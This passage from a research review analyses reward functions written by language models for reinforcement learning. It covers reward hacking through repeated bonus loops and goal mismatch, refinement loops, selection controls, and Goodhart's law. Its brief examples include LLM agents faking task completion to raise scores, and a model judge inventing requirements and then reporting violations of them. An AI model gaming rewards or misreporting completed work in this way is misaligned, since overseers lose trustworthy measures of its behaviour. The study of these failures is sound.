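| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The success and alignment measures mostly agree on the tabletop tasks, but on the humanoid tasks Eureka is ahead on success and RDA is ahead on alignment. A designer who looked only at success would have preferred Eureka, even though its humanoid threw the package.

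RDA's own policies had a similar problem at first. An early one moved the box to the target every time but leaned on it with its torso, and its alignment was 0.30. GPT-5 identified that the reward for hand contact was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, and rewrote the reward function so that it rewarded forward motion of the box only while both hands were touching it. By the end of the search, alignment on this task had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

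Using the torso may not have been a mistake, however. The instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. Leaning on the package maintains contact, unlike throwing it. The requirement to use both hands came from GPT-5's list of subtasks. A vision-language model can therefore add a requirement that wasn't in the instruction and then report that the policy violates it.

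The scores also warrant some caution. RDA selects policies that one OpenAI model rates highly. Another OpenAI model then compares them with policies from Eureka, which never optimized for such ratings. Lee and colleagues used a different model as the judge to reduce this bias, but the two models may still share biases and blind spots. In the flight-booking study described earlier, a language model judge matched human annotators in fewer than half of the cases.

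The reporting is also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues say they divide the mean rating by 5, which can't give a value below 0.2, yet several published scores are lower. For the human dense rewards on the humanoid tasks, their text gives 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success, while their chart and table both give 0.16 and 0.05. Neither problem changes the ranking, but the exact values are uncertain.

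Repetition can be hard to see in a video. The humanoid episodes last up to 500 steps, and GPT-5 receives 20 images per query while GPT-4.1 receives 50. If the images are evenly spaced over a 500-step episode, they are 25 steps apart for GPT-5 and 10 for GPT-4.1. A robot that taps an object on every second step, like the soccer robot vibrating against the ball, could look as if it were standing still next to the object.

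### Counting the payments

Lee and colleagues attribute most of RDA's advantage to visual analysis. In a test on the charger and package tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that reused trained policies raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. But the prompt for that analysis includes the reward components' values at each step as well as the images, so some of the improvement may come from those values, which are much easier to collect.

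The most direct evidence of repeated event exploitation is a count of how often each shaping term gave a reward during an episode. The next table shows these counts for three DoorKey policies with a 640-step limit. None of the policies reaches the goal, and all three trigger the hacking rule.

| Policy | Payments per episode | Total from shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key and opens the door, with one-time bonuses of 0.5 | key 1, door 1 | 1.00 |
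| Walks in circles for 0.02 per forward move | forward 498 | 9.96 |
| Opens and closes the door from step 20, for 0.25 per opening | door 311 | 77.75 |

The counts distinguish the policy that is still learning from the two that are exploiting a loop. They also reveal a term that never gives any reward.

Summary statistics can fail to show that an event was rewarded repeatedly. A component with a minimum of 0, a maximum of 0.25 and a mean of 0.01 per step could have given a reward of 0.25 once in an episode of 25 steps, or about 26 times in an episode of 640. Eureka received the minimum, mean and maximum of each component in the comparison with RDA.

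Even without separate logs, the total return sometimes shows that the agent collected a reward repeatedly. If the designer meant the agent to receive each bonus only once, no episode's return should exceed the sum of the bonuses plus the goal reward. With two bonuses of 0.5 and a goal reward below 1, a total of 2 or more means the agent received some reward more than once. This cutoff follows from the reward code, unlike the fixed 0.5 in the hacking rule. However, it misses loops that run only a few times.

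A reward term can have a high count without being faulty. A term that rewards a robot hand for approaching an object gives reward at almost every step of a good episode, and a potential-based term adds and subtracts reward throughout. For such terms, the log has to record the reward amounts and what the agent had achieved by each point. If the agent keeps collecting reward without making progress, a likely cause is that it is repeating a rewarded event.

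RDA's published log for the package task contains a possible example. In one episode, the box stopped close to the target at about step 312 and stayed there until the episode ended at step 499. The component for closeness to the target remained near 0.92 throughout, the component for stopping nearby was above 0.5, and the robot never received the success bonus. GPT-5 attributed the failure to imprecise final placement. The log is consistent with that explanation, but also with the robot having little incentive to finish, since standing still kept earning reward. Retraining without the two components could help distinguish these explanations.

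Yang and colleagues point out that each added shaping term gives a policy another way to exploit the reward, which is a general reason to track every component. Verma's handbook, which lists training problems by symptom, recommends first checking the reward components and auditing behavior when reward rises while evaluation scores fall. Such counts would also have helped with Verma's own software-repair runs.

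Goal mismatch is harder to find in a log, because a misplaced term may give its reward only once and look normal. For the robot arm that flipped a brick over to raise its bottom face, the log would show the expected reward for lifting. A low task metric shows that something is wrong, but someone still has to work out what the term rewards.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gave a language model −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its written reasoning and +1 otherwise. The reward was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. Instead, the model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guess. The fault is plain from the rule itself, but counting how often each response earned the reward would not have revealed it, because each response could earn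 it only once.

### How studies assign failure labels

No study of generated rewards appears to use "repeated event exploitation" or "goal mismatch" as failure labels. Existing labels overlap with these categories in different ways, and researchers use different methods to assign them.

Wang and colleagues use one set of failure categories for analysis and a separate set of warnings during the search. People identified the categories, which are reward flooding, semantic/API misunderstanding and weak shaping, by reading the generated functions. Numerical rules produce the warnings. The two sets don't match, since no rule detects a misread interface, and the hacking warning doesn't distinguish flooding from other causes of high return and low success. Whether the warnings are correct and whether they help the language model repair a reward are separate questions.

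The closest label to repetition is "Step Loop" in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failures in agents built on language models. The label applies when an agent repeats earlier steps without justification. The category came from an analysis of failed runs and from earlier classifications. It describes only behavior, so it would cover both a confused agent and one that earns a bonus on each repetition.

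Hounwanou and colleagues warn of a "subgoal-completion mismatch", their name for the problem with the completion checker described earlier, which leaves the agent with no signal from its subgoals. This differs from goal mismatch, in which the agent gets a signal for the wrong thing.

A stricter way to assign labels is to replay what the agent did. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) applies this to agents that work through a list of orders and are scored by the completed share of the list. An agent can raise that score by deleting a required order from the list or marking an order complete without evidence. The labeling program repeats every recorded action in a fresh simulator and checks that the final state matches the original. It then undoes the suspected exploit and computes the score again. It labels the agent as hacking only if the agent attempted the exploit and scored higher because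 of it.

The same idea would work for shaping terms. A program could replay an episode and count each bonus only the first time the agent earns it. The circling agent's reward would fall from 9.96 to 0.02, while the agent that fetched the key and opened the door would keep all of its reward. This needs no new training, so it is an easy first step before the once-per-episode test. It measures how much of the old policy's reward came from repetition, but it can't show what a new policy would learn under the capped reward.

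Simpler rules need to be checked against another source. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) uses rules to sort failed episodes into seven types. In an audit, three language models labeled 150 of these episodes without seeing the rules' labels, and at least two models agreed on 88% of them. The rules had assigned 45 of the 150 to two types that depend on information hidden from the models, and no model ever chose either type. For the other five types, the rules matched the models' majority label in 77% of the episodes that had one. The paper therefore uses its labels to compare overall patterns of error, not to explain single episodes, and notes that agreement with language models is not validation by people. Wang and colleagues give no comparable agreement figure for their own audit.

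## Whether failure labels help a language model repair a reward

*Failure labels* are warnings, such as "REWARD HACKING DETECTED", that name a suspected fault for the language model when it revises a reward function. Because a wrong label can still lead to a better function, and a correct one adds nothing if the model would have made the same repair without it, the only way to tell whether labels help is to compare revisions made with and without them. Wang and colleagues ran several such comparisons, and the benefit of the labels became less certain as the comparisons became stricter.

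### The refinement loop

The procedure has six steps:

1. The language model writes a reward function.
2. A new policy trains on the function in a probe run.
3. If at least 95% of episodes succeed, the program goes straight to step 6.
4. Otherwise it applies the warning rules and builds a prompt from the current code, the success rate, the mean shaped reward, any warnings and a fixed list of common failure modes.
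5. The language model revises the function, and the loop returns to step 2. After the third revision, it goes on to step 6.
6. Another new policy gets the full training run on the latest function.

A full run uses up to four calls to the language model and 4,500 training episodes, including 1,500 for the probe runs.

The list in step 4 is the same in every prompt. Besides the warnings about per-step bonuses and action numbers, it includes a note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small and a recommendation to track progress by the agent's position.

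The loop always continues from the newest function, even if a revision makes the reward worse. The third revision enters full training without a probe run.

### One DoorKey-8×8 run, from 29% to 99%

Wang and colleagues publish one run in detail, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer and 42 as the random seed.

| Version | Main changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, 0.01 per step for holding the key, a penalty late in the episode | 29% (probe) |
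| First revision | Removes the holding bonus, adds a bonus for reaching a new furthest column | 67% (probe) |
| Second revision | Raises the door bonus to 0.3, tracks progress separately in each room, adds a penalty for staying in one cell | 78% (probe) |
| Third revision | Final function | 99% (full training) |

The final function drops the late penalty from the first draft and has only three shaping terms. It gives one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and it deducts 0.05 for every step after the agent has stayed in the same cell for more than 60 steps.

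The function also records the furthest column the agent has reached in each room. Wang and colleagues count this tracking among the improvements, but in the published code the records never affect the reward. The function no longer includes the bonus for new columns that the first revision introduced.

The repair therefore consists mostly of removing the holding bonus and discouraging the agent from standing still. Waiting at the closed door with the key from step 15 onwards earned about 0.99 under the first draft but now loses the agent about 2.7 after discounting. The agent can avoid the penalty by stepping back and forth, but earns nothing by doing so.

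None of the warning rules could fire in this run, so it illustrates the fixed list better than the warnings. Haiku did have that list, and its first revision matches two of the recommendations in it by removing a per-step bonus and adding a reward for progress measured by position.

Longer training may also explain part of the rise from 29% to 99%. The first three success rates come from probe runs of 500 episodes, and the last comes from a run of 3,000. Training a policy on the first draft of the reward for 3,000 episodes would show how much of the improvement came from the new code.

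### Refined rewards and first attempts

The main experiment used ten seeds per task and measured success over the last 100 training episodes.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Refined | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
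| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, refined functions did far better than first attempts, and both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava to reach the goal, and on FourRooms, refined functions also did better than first attempts, but policies trained without shaping had the highest average. The loop can't detect that a task needs no shaping, because it never trains a policy on the task's own reward alone for comparison.

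Refinement gives the language model failure labels, but it also provides more attempts and more written advice, and it uses more training episodes. Any of these could raise the success rate, so comparing refinement with a single attempt doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

To check the effect of extra training, Wang and colleagues trained policies on first-attempt functions for the full 4,500 episodes. These policies reached 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8, almost the same as with 3,000 episodes, so more training did not make up for the bad functions. On KeyCorridor, they reached 54.8%, up from 31.2%. That rise is about two fifths of the gap between one attempt and refinement on this task, although some of it may be due to chance. Policies without shaping gained little from the longer training, reaching 4.7% and 12.9% on the two tasks.

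### Taking away the labels and the list

The next two controls keep the loop but change what the language model reads when it revises a function.

| Information for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Code and measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Code, measurements and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Code, measurements, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

In the *metrics-only* control, the model saw its code, the success rate and the mean reward, and was asked to improve the function because the results were suboptimal. The prompt named no failure modes. The success rate was 29 points lower than with the full procedure on DoorKey-8×8 (95% confidence interval 8 to 54) and 75 points lower on KeyCorridor (56 to 91).

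On KeyCorridor, revision from numbers alone did no better than training without shaping, which is good evidence that the gains don't come merely from asking the model to try again. But this control removes both the fixed list and the warnings, so we can't tell which of them matters.

The second control restores the list and leaves out only the warnings. Where possible, it starts from the same first drafts as the full procedure. Restoring the list recovered about two thirds of the loss on DoorKey-8×8 and almost four fifths on KeyCorridor. The recovery is clear on KeyCorridor, where the interval is 32 to 84 points, but the interval on DoorKey-8×8 includes zero.

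The warnings could explain the remaining difference of 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 (interval −2 to 30) and 16 points on KeyCorridor (interval −14 to 47), but neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

The difference on DoorKey-8×8 comes almost entirely from one seed, where the policy reached 1% with the list alone and 100% with the full procedure. The averages over the other nine seeds are 97.2% with the list alone and 97.3% with the full procedure. Wang and colleagues see this seed as a hint that warnings may help in hard cases. But separate requests to a language model can produce quite different functions, so an improvement on one seed could easily be luck.

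The KeyCorridor comparison has another weakness. It measures both controls against the full procedure's headline result of 86.7%, but the five smaller experiments that reran the procedure with default settings had averages of only 35% to 71%. If the true average is closer to these figures, the warnings may add nothing to the list, which reached 70.7% alone. The full procedure would still have a substantial advantage over the metrics-only control.

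### The same first draft, with and without revision

If advice about failure modes is what helps, the model could receive it before writing the first draft. In their strictest test, Wang and colleagues include the fixed advice in the first-draft prompt, along with the full interface specification. They then compare the first draft with its refined version. Each pair shares the same initial function, fixed prompt and training seed.

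The experiment included ten pairs per task with each of three language models: Haiku, the more capable Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model and task | First draft | Refined | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
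| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With this informed prompt, Haiku's first drafts improved by about 21 points on both KeyCorridor and DoorKey-8×8, which suggests that much of the headline gap came from the information the model had at the start. This comparison is approximate because the informed and basic drafts come from separate experiments.

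Opus 5 improved on KeyCorridor in four pairs and tied in the other six, so the result doesn't show that revision is useless. The significance test uses only pairs that differ, and with four of them its smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴, or 0.125, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the improvements are. The design also produces ties, because a first draft that reaches 95% in its probe run goes to full training unchanged and gives the same result in both conditions.

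Revision seems to sometimes repair a bad draft but help little when the first draft is good. The test evaluates the whole revision process, including the extra attempts and the measurements, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the warnings caused it.

### Choosing a good draft instead of repairing a bad one

Because the language model's first attempts vary so much, a designer could request several and keep the best. Wang and colleagues tried this by requesting three functions independently, testing each in a probe run of 500 episodes, and then running full training with the best one. They used the same total number of episodes as for refinement.

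| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| Best of three | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Refined | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

The differences between best-of-three and refinement could all be due to chance. The probability that at least one of three functions works predicts most of the gain from selection. This calculation assumes that each function either works perfectly or fails completely, and that a probe run can show which. If 58.3% of functions work, at least one of three will work 93% of the time, close to the measured 92.3%. For KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, somewhat above the measured 60.1%.

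A second control combines selection with revision. Haiku writes two functions from the informed prompt, and the program tests both and keeps the better one by task success and return. Haiku then writes two revisions using the measurements but no warnings. The program tests these and fully trains the best function. Including four probe runs of 375 episodes each, this method uses 4,500 episodes and four language model calls, the same as the longest refinement run.

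This *population control* averaged higher on both tasks, with 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically significant. The result suggests that a designer can do about as well without warnings if the program can measure task success and choose between functions.

The two methods also differ in how they choose the final function. The population control trains with the best function it has tested, while the refinement loop trains with the latest one, even if the last revision made it worse. This may explain why refinement lowered Haiku's average on KeyCorridor in the prompt-matched test. Testing a loop that used warnings but kept the best-tested function would show whether the warnings or the final choice caused the difference.

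### Where a better function can make a difference

Refinement and selection can help only if the choice of reward function affects the result. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took five generated functions and five training seeds for each of four tasks and trained a policy on all 25 combinations. They estimated the variance due to the function as

σ²_function = (MS_function − MS_error) / 5

MS_function measures how much the average results of the five functions differ. MS_error measures the variation that neither the function nor the seed explains by itself. The calculation for the training seed has the same form, and negative estimates count as zero.

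| Task | Function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a simulated arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

On DoorKey-8×8, nearly all the variation comes from the reward function (confidence interval 66% to 100%), so any method that finds a good function should succeed, with or without failure labels. The function may matter less on KeyCorridor, but the interval there, 0% to 90%, is too wide to establish this.

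The remainder includes cases where a function works with one seed but fails with another. If such cases are common on KeyCorridor, a single probe run poorly predicts how a function will do in full training. That would hurt both selection and refinement, and it would be consistent with the wide spread between reruns. But the analysis has only one policy per combination, so it can't separate these cases from chance.

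### Selecting rewards by soups delivered

All these methods let a policy train on a faulty reward before anything corrects it. Potential-based shaping instead rules out in advance any loops that exploit the shaping term. Other recent proposals change how a program selects rewards, when it uses them, or how much training on them can change the policy.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) selects generated rewards by task performance alone, as Eureka does. The paper uses Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver and none for anything else. A language model writes a program that gives each agent its own shaping reward, which the training procedure scales and adds to the shared points.

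In each of two generations, the language model writes four programs. A validity check rejects any program that has the wrong inputs or outputs, behaves randomly, breaks when a variable is missing, or doesn't limit the size of each shaping reward. A new pair of agents trains on each program that passes. The system keeps the program whose agents earn the most points from soups, not counting shaping rewards.

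The language model also receives three measurements of teamwork: how evenly the shaping rewards are divided between the two agents, whether the agents tend to receive them at the same time, and how closely the agents' actions depend on each other. These measurements guide the next generation but are not used for selection.

| Soups per episode | No generated reward | Best of generation 1 | Best of generation 2 |
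|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 (probably 0.65) | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The published figure of 0.15 soups for Coordination Ring looks like a misprint for 0.65. The agents averaged 13 points there, which is 0.65 soups at 20 points each. Urgun and Gungor also describe the final result as a nearly twelvefold increase, which fits 0.65 but not 0.15.

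The gains are largest in the two kitchens where the agents most need to coordinate, by passing ingredients or keeping out of each other's way. But the published spreads cover repeated episodes with trained agents, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how reliable the gains are. There is also no comparison without the teamwork measurements, so the second generation may have improved because of them or because the system chose the best of four more programs.

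This method discards rewards whose exploitation reduces the number of soups, so Urgun and Gungor overstate its effect when they say it effectively avoids the risk of reward hacking. If a program rewarded a cook for picking up an onion, the cook could keep putting it down and picking it up. The validity check would limit the reward for each pickup but not the number of pickups in a 200-step episode. The search would probably discard such a program, but only after a pair of agents had trained on it. If all the programs had such a fault, the system would still pick one of them.

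### Comparing rewards partway through training

A probe run tests a reward on a policy that starts untrained. Some rewards may look useless at that stage because the policy never reaches the situations where they would help. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares candidate rewards at several points during training.

At each checkpoint, the program copies the learner once for every candidate reward, including its policy, its estimates of future reward and the state of the training procedure. Each copy trains briefly on its own candidate, and the program then scores them all on the same task metric. Because the copies start identical, differences in earlier experience can't affect the comparison. If one reward scores best early and another reliably scores best later, the program switches from the first to the second, but it doesn't switch when the results are unclear.

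The main test used FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task with sparse success, and a small set of structured rewards. One is a dense reward that helps the policy get started, and another stays closer to the task. Eight seeds gave these average success scores:

| Training method | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task-like reward throughout, with extra training to match the cost of comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
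| Dense reward first, early switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward first, later switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training alone produced about 70% of the improvement in peak success, and the difference between the early switch and the task-like reward is not statistically significant (p = 0.305). The final scores are better evidence for switching, since extra training didn't improve them. Much of the benefit disappeared when the switch came later.

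For rewards written by a language model, the best schedule depended on the set of rewards. The early switch raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 in a minimally filtered set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a set that people had lightly edited. Wu and colleagues conclude that no fixed schedule suits every set.

They also report that comparisons become informative once the policy is competent enough. The detailed results for FrankaCabinet are less consistent. At checkpoint 500, no comparison met their standard for reliability. At checkpoint 1,500, all three comparisons met the standard, but the ones after 50 and 100 training updates favored one reward and the one after 400 updates favored another. At checkpoint 2,000, none met it. A competent policy may be necessary for a useful comparison, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

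This method can prevent some exploitation as well as discard bad rewards. If a dense reward helps at first but later encourages the agent to stop halfway, the program can limit the damage by withdrawing it in time. However, the comparison detects only faults that lower the task metric within a short training run. It would miss a loop that the policy learns after the last checkpoint, and switching to another reward with its own loop would not help.

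### Keeping the policy close to a reference

A student project from a Stanford reinforcement learning course tested a restriction on the policy itself. The students trained simulated robot arms on rewards written by GPT-4o and subtracted a penalty for behaving differently from a reference policy trained on sparse task reward:

J(π) = E[Σ rₜ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' choices of action differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the net reward from a loop if the reference policy would rarely choose the same actions. It can therefore prevent exploitation during training, but only if it is larger than the reward from the loop.

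With β at 0.01, the success rate for picking up an object and moving it to a target was 93%, compared with 52% for a reward refined as in Eureka. This gain is weak evidence about reward hacking, because the refined reward for an episode already had a correlation of 0.96 with whether the episode succeeded. With the penalty, the correlation fell to 0.72 and the rate of abrupt movements more than doubled. On a second task, sliding an object to a target, success was 58% with the penalty and 64% without it.

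The result also depends heavily on β. When the students raised β to 0.1, success fell to 17% on the first task and 6% on the second, probably because the policy had to stay too close to the reference to learn from the generated reward.

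## How these failures relate to Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People today usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants:

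- *Regressional:* The proxy equals the goal plus noise. Picking the highest proxy value also picks favorable noise, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggests.
- *Extremal:* Optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship with the goal, and the relationship is different there.
- *Causal:* Someone raises the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the test scores.
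- *Adversarial:* Another agent, with different goals, responds to the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

### Which variant fits which failure

Repeated event exploitation fits the extremal variant best. An inexperienced agent in DoorKey opens the door a few times at most, and episodes in which it does come closer to success than episodes in which it doesn't. A policy that opens the door 311 times is far outside that range. In this subtype, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, the proxy tracks the goal up to some value and behaves differently beyond it. A one-time bonus keeps the number of rewards in the range where a reward still indicates progress.

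Goal mismatch fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The robot arm raised the brick's bottom face by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it, and the face reached an ordinary height, not an extreme one.

Some cases are harder to classify because reinforcement learning involves both selection and intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish extremal from causal effects by whether someone selects among existing states or intervenes to change them. Training selects policies by their return, while each policy acts on the grid. An agent that drops the key to pick it up again is therefore also manipulating the proxy. The Atari agent that stayed at the top of the ladder combines both failures, and so both variants of Goodhart's law.

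Both failures could also count as adversarial, but the extremal and causal labels are more informative here. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra story, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A policy network has no old goal, so its new goal is just the metric, and closing a door to reopen it closely resembles breeding cobras for the bounty. But by that reasoning every policy trained on an imperfect reward is an adversary, so the label doesn't distinguish one such policy from another. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, also objects that the category is too broad to be very useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the label more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. It considers the language models in its experiments too weak for that, and a small network in a grid world is weaker still.

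### Four policies in DoorKey

Suppose the DoorKey function gives 0.2 once for the key but 0.25 every time the door is opened, because the language model omitted the door's flag. In the table, episodes are limited to 640 steps, and the random policy picks up the key in one in ten episodes and gets no further. Returns are undiscounted sums of the rewards.

| Policy | Shaped return | Success |
|---|---|---|
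| Acts at random | 0.02 | 0% |
| Fetches the key and stops | 0.20 | 0% |
| Fetches the key, opens the door, reaches the goal at step 40 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Fetches the key, then opens and closes the door from step 20 | 77.95 | 0% |

Over the first three policies, success never falls as the shaped return rises, and the correlation between success and shaped return is 0.99. A designer who had seen only these three would have had good reason to trust the shaped return. Adding the looping policy changes the correlation to −0.32. Discounting narrows the gap between looping and finishing, but looping is still worth about 10.4, compared with about 1.0 for finishing.

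The effect of Goodhart's law depends on the size of the gap between proxy and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If the discrepancy has a power-law tail that is thicker than the goal's, very large discrepancies are more common, and the proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the proxy. A bonus without a cap can produce such large discrepancies. Shaping adds at most 0.45 to the return of each of the first three policies, but 77.95 to the return of the looping policy.

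### What an unhackable proxy would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether two reward functions ever rank a pair of policies in opposite ways. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two functions. The functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

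and *unhackable* otherwise. Ties are allowed. If J₁ is the shaped return and J₂ the return from DoorKey's own reward, the first three policies in the table contain no such pair, while finishing and looping form one.

Restoring the door's flag lowers the looping policy's return to 0.45. The shaped reward and the task reward then no longer rank any two of the four policies in opposite orders, but they still do so for other policies. For example, a policy that opens the door and then stops gets a shaped return of 0.45 and nothing from the task. A policy that reaches the goal at step 40 in one episode out of ten and does nothing in the others gets a shaped return of 0.14, of which 0.09 comes from the task. The first policy has a higher shaped return than the second but a lower task return. So even a reward with one-time bonuses is hackable, although agents trained on such bonuses can solve the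 puzzle.

The definition is so demanding because returns are linear in visit counts. Let F^π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in that space. The return measures how far the point lies in that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, there is some move that raises one return and lowers the other. Around a policy where every small change of behavior is possible, this move is always available.

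Their Theorem 1 applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. An *open set* includes, for each policy in it, all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives all the policies the same return, and two functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically. The result also holds for near-optimal policies, because the set of these policies contains an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem differently, using the gradients of the returns.

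The abstract of the 2022 paper gives a shorter version of the theorem, in which two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This version leaves out equivalent pairs, which the full theorem allows and which matter most for shaping. For example, DoorKey's own reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping rank all policies identically, so they are unhackable even though neither is constant.

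On a finite set of policies, unhackable pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent usually exist. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

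Skalse and colleagues state that such a pair exists for every finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. This condition is needed because, in a set of just two policies, any two non-trivial reward functions rank the policies either the same way, which makes the functions equivalent, or in opposite ways, which makes them hackable.

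Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. A designer can often settle for a bound on how much true return is lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if the proxy return and the true return differ by at most ε for every policy, the best policy under the proxy has a true return at most 2ε below the highest achievable.

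With both flags in place, shaping adds between 0 and 0.45 to the undiscounted return of any DoorKey policy. Subtracting a constant 0.225 from the shaped return does not change how policies rank, and it leaves a difference of at most 0.225 between the shaped and task returns. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore earns at most 0.45 less from the task than the best possible policy. If the quickest possible finish is at step 40 and earns 0.94, the policy still earns at least 0.49 from the task, which requires succeeding in more than half of its episodes. Without the door's flag, the difference can reach 77.95 and the bound is useless. A small error on a sample of episodes does not establish such a bound, because the bound must hold for every policy, including untested ones. A flag in the code ensures that it does.

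### Why a proxy helps before it hurts

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why training on a proxy often improves the true return at first and later reduces it. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both returns grow while the policy is inside the shape. When the policy reaches a side, it can only move along that side, and the new direction may reduce the true return.

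As a simplified example, suppose a policy spends a share x of its time on finishing the task and a share y on collecting a repeatable bonus, with x + y at most 1. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + 2y. A policy that starts at x = y = 0.1 raises both, y twice as fast as x, until it has no spare time left at x = 0.37 and y = 0.63. After that, the proxy can grow only if the policy moves time from the task to the bonus, which it does until x = 0 and y = 1.

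Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the decline. Let R₁ be the proxy, θ an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, and η the vector of visit counts. Training stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖η(πᵢ₊₁) − η(πᵢ)‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖

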